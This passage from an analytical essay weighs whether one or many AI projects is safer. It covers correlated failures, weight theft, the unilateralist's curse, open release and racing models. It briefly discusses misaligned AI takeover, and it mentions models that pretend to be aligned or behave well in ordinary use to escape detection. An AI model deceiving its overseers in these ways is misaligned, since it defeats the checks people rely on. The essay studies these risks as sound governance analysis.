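The in-between case is one way to express another of Hadshar's replies to Scher, that she worries more about a single dominant misaligned AI than about misaligned systems in a world that also contains powerful aligned ones. In this case, the other projects' systems can contain one misaligned AI but not two, while a lone project has no others to contain its failure. Two projects are therefore much safer than one, but the risk rises back above 5% once there are eight. Davidson apparently made a similar point in a later comment, that two projects are probably better than one and also better than six, though his worry about six was mainly racing.

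Containment might also work only some of the time. For five projects to be no riskier than one, the other projects would have to stop about 80% of misaligned systems. Scher expects them to fail. He thinks superintelligent AI would compress about a century of technological progress into five years and produce many lethal technologies, and the aligned systems would have to defend against all of them. Even with a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent threats, they would have only a 60% chance of stopping all ten. The effect of adding projects therefore depends heavily on whether attack is easier than defense.

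People's beliefs about which case applies could also affect how hard they try. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free ride least in weakest-link cases and most in best-shot cases, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. If AI companies believed one success would save everyone, each would have a reason to leave expensive alignment research to the others, and five projects might include only one or two serious attempts. The effect could be weaker for companies than for experimental subjects, since a company also needs its own AI to behave as intended.

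### Projects that fail together

All these figures assume that projects fail independently. If every project shares one flaw with a 5% chance of being fatal, then either all of them fail or none do, and every entry in the table becomes 5% regardless of the number of projects.

When projects share some of their flaws, the risk of disaster changes very differently in the weakest-link and best-shot cases. Suppose each of five projects still has a total risk of 5%, but part of that risk comes from a flaw common to all five.

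| Chance of a fatal shared flaw | At least one project fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23% | 3 in 10 million |
| 1% | 19% | 1% |
| 2% | 16% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw lowers the weakest-link risk slightly but makes the best-shot risk about 30,000 times larger. So someone who wants many projects because one may succeed should care more about how different the projects are than about how many there are.

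Bostrom points out that AI systems based on the same template might all contain the same control flaw. Openness could make this more likely, because companies can reuse each other's code and algorithms. But systems from a single developer would also tend to be alike, so he considers the net effect of openness on diversity unclear. If having many AIs helps with control, he thinks it might be better for one developer to build them all, because that developer could keep their capabilities balanced. A single project could also train its systems by several methods.

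Bostrom also describes a danger that the urn leaves out. Several AIs could cause a disaster by interacting in ways that nobody expected, even if none of them would have caused one alone. Simple trading algorithms contributed to a failure of this kind in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

Different companies' safety methods may have the same weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail. Three techniques that take few resources to adopt share almost all the same failure conditions. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three could fail if a model learned early on to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an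 answer were not much easier than producing it.

Dung and Mai illustrate why the correlation between failures matters with an example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, that chance is 10%, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

Dung and Mai's analysis also suggests that competition makes projects more alike. The techniques with the fewest failure modes would put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. "Scientist AI", for instance, would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid such techniques for fear of falling behind, and think publicly funded projects might be better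 placed to try them. One public project with an unusual method could therefore add more diversity than several new companies, whether or not the existing companies continued. Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. They identify conditions under which techniques might fail, but don't estimate how often the techniques would fail together.

### Measurements of shared errors

Researchers have measured how often models from different companies get the same questions wrong, which is indirect evidence about whether they might also be misaligned together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item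 on average.

Kohli converts the average correlation between models, r, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of models. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the formula gives about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the result above 2.6. Forecasting errors may be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

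Separate ownership doesn't guarantee that models will make independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model from Google and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. It also finds that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors.

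How much diversity helps depends on how common failures are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same claims. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, they make an error together with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one of their tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell. The individual models made so many errors that many overlapped by chance. Correlation matters more when failures are rarer. For two projects with a 5% risk each, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the chance that both fail by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%. If their failures were fully independent,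 that chance would be 0.25%.

With more than two projects, even accurate correlations between pairs can give a misleading estimate of the chance that all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 math problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total, while the rate predicted from pairwise correlations was only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on so few problems, but Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the chance that all models fail.

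For example, suppose three projects, A, B and C, each fail half the time, and any two of them fail together a quarter of the time. This could happen if there were four equally likely results: all three fail, only A fails, only B fails, or only C fails. The chance of total failure would then be 25%. But the same failure rates are possible with four different equally likely results: none fails, only A and B fail, only A and C fail, or only B and C fail, which would make total failure impossible.

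Others also have to be able to recognize a success before it can help them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of legal questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Companies could similarly pass over a sound alignment method for a popular flawed one if they couldn't tell which was sound.

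Wrong answers might be correlated just because some questions are hard, although in Kohli's tests difficulty explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's performance and what independent voting would have achieved. More importantly, two models can misread the same sentence without sharing a dangerous aim. The measurements make it implausible to assume by default that projects are completely independent, but they don't provide a correlation that can be used directly in the tables above.

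### Theft of model weights

Theft of a model's weights is closer to a pure weakest-link case, because a thief needs only one set. Scher illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose hackers have a 50% chance of stealing from one central project. If there are three projects, the hackers divide their effort, and their chance against each falls to 33%. But their chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. For three projects to be as secure as one, the chance against each would have to fall to 21%.

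Scher also expects a government project to invest at least as much in security as the average company, while the companies that invest less than average would be easier to steal from. The calculation assumes that the three companies' models are about equally capable, which he admits is a bad assumption. If one company were far ahead, a theft from one of the others would matter less.

Hadshar and Davidson agree that a single project would probably have better security, but Forethought's note gives several reasons it might not be safer overall. It could attract more serious attacks sooner, leaving less time to prepare. With Scher's figures, the single project's advantage would disappear if the extra attention raised the hackers' chance of success from 50% to 70%. A government could also provide or require strong security at several companies, and a very large project might have more points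 of attack than several smaller ones because of its many staff and buildings. Hadshar and Davidson consider the net effect on theft unclear. They think centralization is more likely to keep weights from less capable groups than from China, which has great resources and would have a stronger motive to steal from a single project.

The companies' defenses may not be independent either. If all three used the same vulnerable software, one exploit could work against all of them. The chance of at least one theft would then be closer to the chance for a single company, but the thieves might steal three models instead of one.

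A stolen model has the same flaws as the original, but its new owner could train it further or remove its safeguards, which would amount to another draw from the urn. A central project can therefore keep the number of draws low only while its weights are secure.

### Tests of the two cases and the effect of capability

Experiments could help show whether AI is closer to the weakest-link or the best-shot case. Researchers could train an AI to misbehave in a closed environment and see how often equally capable systems stop it. In the example with five projects, a success rate well above 80% would favor keeping all five, and a rate well below it would favor having one. Researchers could also test every leading company's models for deception and power-seeking in the same situations. To measure correlated failure, they would need to record how often all the models fail together as well as how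 often each pair does. Davidson's view would also become more plausible if rival companies quickly adopted a published safety method that made their products slower or more expensive.

The answer may change as AI becomes more capable. Researchers can study a misaligned system that is too weak to do much harm and warn others about it, so extra projects at this stage could make later ones safer. Davidson thinks the good-apple view is right by a large margin at the capability levels when he wrote and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman and can design world-ending weapons. Scher disagrees and still thinks defense is harder than attack, except for defenses that amount to central control.

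If Davidson is right, it would be best to have several projects while failures are survivable and fewer once they are not. It would be hard to know when to switch. Scher notes that an advanced misaligned model would probably behave well in everyday use, so a lack of visible failures would not show that having more projects was safe. Failures may also become more correlated across projects as models become more capable. More accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, and if this extends to misalignment, the number of projects will matter less over time and the safety of their shared methods will matter more.

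## Why independent decision-makers act too often

The urn argument applies even if all the projects agree about what is wise, because it is about repeated risks. Independent control has another drawback when they disagree. If any one of several groups can take a step that affects everybody, the most optimistic group decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the resulting tendency to act too often the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

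"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a hypothetical case in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the costs and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone. Similarly, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some, thinking that a few "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

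The problem in these examples can arise even if nobody is selfish or unusually reckless. Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. Even if bidders' estimates are right on average, the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value.

### The chance that somebody acts

Suppose N agents are each considering the same action, which would add V to the common good whoever took it. None of them knows V. Each one's estimate is V plus a random error d, and each acts if the estimate is above zero. An agent therefore holds back if d is no greater than −V. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning that F(y) is the chance of an error no greater than y, each agent holds back with probability F(−V). If the errors are independent, all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N, so the chance that somebody acts is

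1 − F(−V)^N

If a harmful action has value V = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), then F(1) is about 0.84, so a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. When any of five agents can act alone, at least one does so 58% of the time (1 − 0.84⁵), and with ten agents the figure is 82%. But if the five decide by majority vote, they take the harmful action only 3% of the time, because at least three of them would have to overestimate its value by more than 1.

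Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken agent can block a good action. If V = +1, each of the five agents approves 84% of the time, but at least one refuses 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

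| Who decides | Harmful action goes ahead (V = −1) | Good action fails to happen (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person | 16% | 16% |
| Majority of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

The majority makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the lone decider. The model therefore supports pooling judgments, and it supports a lone controller only when the alternative is letting anyone act.

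These figures depend on how large V is compared with the errors, so making the stakes a thousand times larger changes none of them if the errors grow in proportion. If V were −3 and the errors stayed the same, at least one of the five would act less than 1% of the time, since hardly anyone would mistake so bad an action for a good one. The curse is worst when an action is bad but informed people disagree about whether it is good or bad. AI often fits this description. The optimist and the pessimist in the first section, whose 90% and 5% estimates were reversed, would put the average value of AI at about +85 and −85.

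### How to correct the bias

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who wants to serve the common good should become less willing to act alone, or to block others alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest several ways to do this.

The agents could start by sharing their estimates. If the five in the example did so honestly and acted on the average, they would take the harmful action only 1.3% of the time. Averaging works better than a majority vote because it takes into account how good or bad each agent thinks the action is. But the agents may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts. Sometimes sharing the information is itself the action in dispute. For example, if scientists accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, they could not consult widely about publishing the discovery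 without revealing it.

An agent who can't consult anyone can still demand stronger evidence before acting. The agent's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, which is evidence that the action is bad. Sensible bidders in an auction similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because winning would suggest that they had overestimated it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold on the assumption that V also follows a standard normal distribution. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two agents should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. With a threshold of 1, four agents would take the V = −1 action 9% of the time instead of 50%, but they would miss the V = +1 action 6% of the time instead of almost never.

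The best policy can even be to ignore some favorable signals at random. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example in which each agent sees a green or red light that is correct 75% of the time. If five agents all act whenever they see green, a bad action goes ahead 76% of the time. Assuming that good and bad actions are equally common and matter equally, each agent should ignore about 57% of green lights, chosen at random. Bad actions then go ahead 43% of the time, and good ones still do 86% of the time.

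To do these calculations, each agent must know roughly how many others could act and how accurate their judgments are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually know this, so they also consider simple rules for choosing one member to decide, such as picking the tallest. An arbitrary rule removes the group's bias toward acting, because the person it picks is no more likely to be an optimist than a pessimist. Agents can also defer to existing laws and customs, although national laws may only recreate the problem among countries, with the most permissive one determining the outcome.

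A vote is usually better. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety together, and the pause held until they settled on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. Agents who cannot hold a vote can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would approve. Both rules fit Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", because people follow the group's judgment but may still think it is wrong.

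It is less clear who should vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result excludes the views of people who decided long ago that the action was a bad idea and so never acquired the means to take it. A vote among the companies that train frontier models would have this flaw, since people who think nobody should build such systems rarely start companies to build them.

### What a lone controller leaves uncorrected

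Putting one person in charge of a decision is much like letting the tallest member decide. No one more optimistic can act without the controller's approval, so the group's bias toward acting disappears. The controller's own errors remain, and no one else can correct them. To do as well as a majority of five, a lone controller would need errors about half as large as a typical voter's. A consistent bias would do more damage. Someone who overestimated the value of every action by an average of 1 would take the V = −1 action half the time. In a group vote, members' different biases would partly cancel out.

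Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, argues that concentrating political authority makes a society's results more volatile, as in the earlier example of choosing one random ruler. Selecting leaders carefully would help, but Sah doubts it can do enough, because candidates learn to pass the tests and the qualities a society needs change faster than its methods of choosing people.

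A controller can also ask for advice. If a single project consulted five independent experts and always followed the majority, it would have the 3% error rate even though it had sole authority. The same five experts would produce the 58% rate if each ran a company that could act alone. The error rate falls when more independent judgments go into each decision, and a single project can use many or few. But a controller free to ignore the experts may do so when the decision matters most.

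### Hierarchies, polyarchies and the cost of each error

Economists had studied this trade-off long before anyone named the curse. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare two ways of organizing a pair of reviewers who sometimes make mistakes. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can accept a project, and one that the first rejects gets a second chance with the other. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval from both. If each reviewer accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and the hierarchy with probability p². The difference is

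2p(1 − p)

This is also the probability that the reviewers disagree. The polyarchy accepts every project with mixed reviews, and the hierarchy rejects them all. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones. It is the better system only if projects with mixed reviews are worth accepting on average.

Suppose a fraction a of all projects are good. A good project gains G and has a probability p₁ of passing one reviewer, while a bad project loses L and has a probability p₂ of passing. The polyarchy does better if

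a × G × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − a) × L × p₂(1 − p₂)

With the accuracy assumed above, p₁ is 84% and p₂ is 16%. The polyarchy then accepts 97% of good projects and 29% of bad ones, compared with 71% and 3% for the hierarchy. If half of all projects are good, the polyarchy is better whenever G is larger than L. But if a bad project loses ten times what a good one gains, the polyarchy is better only if more than 91% of projects are good.

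Reviewers may also adapt to the system they work in. In a polyarchy, they know that nobody will check a project they accept and that the other reviewer may already have rejected it, so they have reason to be stricter. When Sah and Stiglitz allowed for this in one example, the polyarchy outperformed the hierarchy if most projects were bad, partly reversing their earlier result. In a 1984 version of the paper, they concluded that the conditions favoring polyarchies seemed more plausible.

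That conclusion is about economies, where a failed product costs its investors some money and a successful one can change an industry. Sah notes that almost every major office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for photocopying. If Xerox had needed the other companies' consent, it might never have sold copiers. An economy can survive many bad products but may not survive bad decisions about advanced AI.

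A committee can require any number of votes, so there are more options than these two systems. Sah shows that the best number to require rises as the expected value of the available projects falls. The table applies his method to five voters with the accuracy assumed above, when good and bad actions are equally common.

| Loss from a bad action, as a multiple of the gain from a good one | Best rule for five voters |
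|---|---|
| Under 1/4,200 | Always act |
| 1/4,200 to 1/150 | One vote is enough |
| 1/150 to 1/5 | Two votes |
| 1/5 to 5 | Three votes |
| 5 to 150 | Four votes |
| 150 to 4,200 | All five votes |
| Over 4,200 | Never act |

Letting any one of the five act alone makes sense only if a good action gains at least 150 times as much as a bad one loses. Giving each of them a veto makes sense only if the loss is at least 150 times the gain. Someone with an extreme-outcome belief expects enormous gains or losses, but if the two are about equal, a simple majority is the best rule. The table gives a higher threshold only when the loss is much larger than the gain. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2012) justifies a supermajority rule for cooling the planet on the same grounds, that the two possible errors are not equally harmful.

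### Open release as a unilateral decision

Releasing a frontier model's weights resembles the action in the theoretical model. One developer is enough to make the capability available, and the effects depend little on which developer it is. A release is also permanent. Developers cannot ensure that every downloaded copy gets safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can pass copies on without the developer's knowledge.

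Developers also judge these releases separately. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) reports that OpenAI released an open model weaker than its own best system and that Meta, which had long favored open release, delayed its largest model. Neither company could hold other developers to the same caution, and in June 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM 5.2, which, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, performs within one percentage point of the leading American models.

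An early example involved GPT-2, a text generator whose largest version OpenAI withheld in 2019 because it was worried about misuse. *OpenGPT-2* describes how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modeling, built a copy using about $50,000 worth of computing and released it. Another person had tried to build a copy and then discussed with others whether to release it. *Addendum* explains that this person decided against it, even though the copy was much worse than OpenAI's and its flaws looked easy to fix. Sharing information prevented that release, but the capability still became public because the Brown group had reached the opposite conclusion.

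The Brown group's decision was not clearly a mistake. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that many others could do the same and that models like GPT-2 were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. Willison (2024) noted in *GPT-2 five years later* that anyone could by then train a similar model for about $20. If a capability is about to become common, releasing it early does little extra harm. Commey (2026) argues more generally in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability.

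This reasoning can be self-fulfilling, though. If five developers each think a release would be harmful but expect one of the others to go ahead, each may decide holding back is pointless. The release then happens even though all five correctly judged it harmful. To prevent this, they would need a way to commit to holding back. Pooling their estimates would not help, because they already agree.

### Why training decisions fit less well

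Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is trying to serve the common good, but companies that train frontier models want to make money too. In Commey's model, a private laboratory weighs its profit against whatever share of the harm it counts. Suppose an action has a social value of −1, and a company would earn 0.5 from it while counting only a tenth of the harm. The action is then worth 0.4 to the company, even if it knows all the facts. Asking the company to be humble about its estimates would not change that, but making it liable for the harm might.

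Self-interest also affects views about open release. Artzi observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that academics support open models partly because their research, including Artzi's own, depends on them. The US government could have similarly practical motives for opposing open models, since they erode the American industrial lead.

Developers' errors are also unlikely to be independent. They read the same research, hire from the same small pool and mostly believe that building advanced AI is worthwhile. Suppose half of the variance in each agent's error is common to all five. The chance that at least one takes the V = −1 action falls from 58% to 41%, because the agents' estimates are less spread out. But a majority is wrong 11% of the time instead of 3%, and a lone decider is still wrong 16% of the time. If the errors were entirely shared, every rule in the first table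 would produce the same 16%. Shared errors weaken both the case against independent action and the case for voting. Including people from outside the industry would restore some of voting's advantage.

The value of a training run may also depend on who carries it out. If a careful company would produce a safe system and a careless company would produce a dangerous one, they have no single V to estimate. A second release of the same weights changes little, but a second company's training run creates another system that could be misaligned, so its risk falls under the urn argument.

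Independent governments can do too little as well as too much. Suppose five countries are considering an agreement to slow AI development that works only if all of them sign. If the agreement is worth +1 and each country judges it separately, it fails 58% of the time, even though all five want what is best for the world. The same countries could therefore allow too many dangerous releases and sign too few useful treaties. Following a majority vote would reduce both kinds of error, but a country that can refuse to sign the treaty can also refuse to be bound by the vote.

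### Dissidents, whistleblowers and the historical record

Some admired decisions would have broken the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought a leak would not serve the common good, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. In the 2013 version, they also acknowledge that the principle seems to have the "embarrassing" implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes around the Sun.

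More generally, Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have made history go better, since mavericks were responsible for much of what people now regard as progress. They offer several explanations. People may remember the successes more readily than the failures. Innovators' many separate bets may have amounted to one large bet on science, which happened to pay off. Or people in the past may have been far too deferential to authority, and the curse may have offset that bias. In that case, correcting only the curse would have made things worse, and it still could wherever the pressure to conform remains strong. They think this pressure has weakened in science since the Enlightenment.

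*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that the pressure against acting alone is still too strong. Dissenters face lawsuits, lost funding and disapproval from friends, and better ways of doing things are already hard to find. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for special caution, but says that people already understand the dangers there and that well-meaning individuals acting alone are a minor part of the problem. This argument is less convincing for AI, because experts disagree about how dangerous a release would be and some developers sincerely believe that openness is safer.

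A commenter on the essay pointed out that counting opinions can mislead. If 90% of people take their view of a subject from the same guru, their agreement amounts to one judgment. The other 10% may have reached the opposite view by many separate routes, so their agreement could be better evidence. The commenter advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which requires them to feel free to disagree before the group decides.

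Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people consider worthless, and most of the ideas are, but society benefits from the attempts. In the voting table, these are cases where a mistake does little harm compared with the benefit of a success, so one vote in favor can be enough to go ahead.

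Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, because society has had little chance to develop safeguards for them. He gives future AI as an example of all three. In 2016 he singled out large technology companies, which can deliver a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to undo the effects. Licensing laws would add some of the missing safeguards, at least in the countries that passed them.

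Conformity can also help people cooperate at everyone else's expense. The 2013 paper gives the example of mafia bosses whose cartel would collapse if any one of them left. Everyone else is better off if each boss leaves as soon as it suits him. An agreement among the leading AI companies to withhold their models could both prevent a reckless release and protect the companies from competition, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which purpose it mainly served.

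Employees of AI companies may face decisions like Ellsberg's. One might reveal that a company has hidden a safety problem, while another might leak a model's weights. Both would be acting alone, but the consequences of being wrong are very different. A false alarm about safety may harm the company and waste investigators' time, but others can check the claim and correct it, whereas nobody can recall leaked weights. This difference could justify a rule that lets any employee report a danger but requires several people to approve a release.

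## Competition between projects and the ability to slow down

As with open releases, developers may keep going even if they all agree the field is moving too fast, because each expects the others to overtake it if it stops.

### How a short lead removes the option to pause

Bostrom uses the example of a safety fix that needs six more months of work. A developer a year ahead of its nearest rival can make the fix and still finish first. If the lead is only two months, the rival will overtake the developer during the pause and may launch a system without the fix. The developer would lose its lead, perhaps without making anyone safer, so it may skip the fix even if it would gladly have spent the six months if it had no rivals.

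Some safety measures limit what a product can do instead of delaying it. A company might have to remove a profitable skill from its model or require human approval for each action the model takes. A long lead helps less with these measures, because the limits remain after launch. Bostrom worries that openness makes the race closer, which makes it more likely that no developer can win while using safety measures that delay or limit its product.

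Leads are currently short. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. On those figures, the leading American company could not spend six months on the fix alone without losing its lead, but the American companies might be able to keep theirs over Chinese developers if they all merged or agreed to wait.

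### A mathematical model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

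Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and turning a loss into a win gains it e × s. But it also makes its own victories, which happen 1/n of the time, less safe by x. The gain and the cost balance when es/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses

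s = μ/(ne)

or complete safety if this is above 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A larger μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the result depends on D, the leader's advantage over the second team. The second team can overtake a leader with safety s only by dropping its own safety below s − D. It prefers this to losing if s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e. The leader therefore cannot raise its safety above D/e without giving the second team a reason to cut safety and overtake it. The table shows the chance of disaster with μ = 1.

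| Teams | Capabilities unknown, e = 0.5 | Capabilities unknown, e = 1 | Capabilities public, e = 1 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 91% |

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race became more dangerous when teams knew each other's progress. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team can assume it has an average chance of winning, so it has some reason to make its AI safe. When the teams know that two of them are nearly level, those two have a strong reason to take fewer safety precautions.

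In this model, adding a team sometimes reduces the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity is very low (e = 0.1), going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 39% to 38%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, and a more capable team can take more precautions without falling behind.

As with the earlier expected-value comparison, multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand doesn't change the result, which depends on how a rival's victory compares with a disaster. Suppose a team values its own victory at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that e = 0.5. If it decides that a disaster would be −900, e falls to 0.05, and five such teams would choose complete safety. But if it also decides that a rival's victory would be −900, perhaps because it expects a permanent tyranny, e rises to 1 and the risk with five teams is 80%. Believing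 that extreme outcomes are possible can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether teams consider a rival's victory a catastrophe.

### What the model assumes and what later ones changed

The model assumes that one team wins and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This leaves out the urn argument, in which every project adds its own risk, and any chance that the losers' systems could contain a dangerous one. Teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and cannot negotiate, watch each other or drop out. More safety always means slower development in the model, although in practice an AI that follows instructions reliably may also sell better. The percentages in the table are therefore useful for comparing arrangements but not for forecasting.

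Later models relaxed some of these assumptions. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager let luck as well as performance decide the winner. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, and that revealing capabilities can either raise or lower the risk, raising it when rivals discover that they are close. This makes the earlier result about information less general, though it still applies today, when several companies know that they are nearly level.

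In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts modeled a race with many rounds, in which unsafe developers may suffer setbacks or get caught. If the race can be won soon, developers who ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, so regulation can help. If winning would take much longer, society would under some conditions do better to encourage risk-taking than to enforce safety rules. A regulator would therefore need to know roughly how soon the race could be won, which is one of the things AI researchers disagree about most.

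### Whether merging projects would help

In Armstrong's model, a lone team has no one to beat, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. A real monopoly might still hurry because of an election, a budget deadline or a wish to cure diseases sooner. In Forethought's research note, Hadshar and Davidson add that teams within a single project could race each other. They still expect a single Western project to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain separate companies.

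A Western merger would also leave China in the race. In the version of the model with unknown capabilities, the danger depends on the number of teams multiplied by their hostility, e, so fewer but more hostile teams may be no safer. Five teams with e = 0.4 have a 50% chance of disaster. If a merger leaves two teams but raises e to 1, the chance is still 50%.

It is uncertain whether a merger would raise hostility or how it would affect the American lead. Hadshar and Davidson think that pooling the West's computing power would speed up Western AI development. That speedup could reduce racing, because a bigger early lead would give the leader more time to pause later. They think a pause would be most valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI, when AI could first threaten humanity's survival.

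They also give several reasons why the lead might not grow. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. China might centralize its own development in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

As a hypothetical example of how these effects could combine, suppose the United States is nine months ahead. Pooling computing power adds three months to the lead, bureaucracy subtracts two, and China responds by speeding up its own program, which subtracts five. The remaining five months are too short for Bostrom's six-month fix. If China hadn't responded, the lead would have been ten months. The American companies could have kept the original nine-month lead without merging by agreeing to wait, provided they all kept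 the agreement and China did not respond to it.

Even a longer lead helps only if the project uses it to improve safety. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that centralized development to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. They expect centralization to intensify the race with China overall without significantly reducing the risk of AI takeover, though they stress their uncertainty. This prediction seems more plausible for a project whose founders promise victory than for one set up to stop dangerous training runs, but a legislature would probably be more willing to approve the first kind.

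### The case against racing

A country might accept these dangers if losing the race were much worse. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give three arguments against the view that powerful countries would serve their own interests by racing to build AGI before their competitors.

First, racing would substantially raise catastrophic risks. It would leave less opportunity for safety research, and it could make nuclear war more likely, because a nuclear power that expected a rival to gain a permanent military advantage might act first. Second, the winner may gain less than supporters of racing think, since it probably could not completely dominate the losers. Third, countries could get most of the supposed benefits at much lower risk through international cooperation, perhaps along with carefully designed deterrence.

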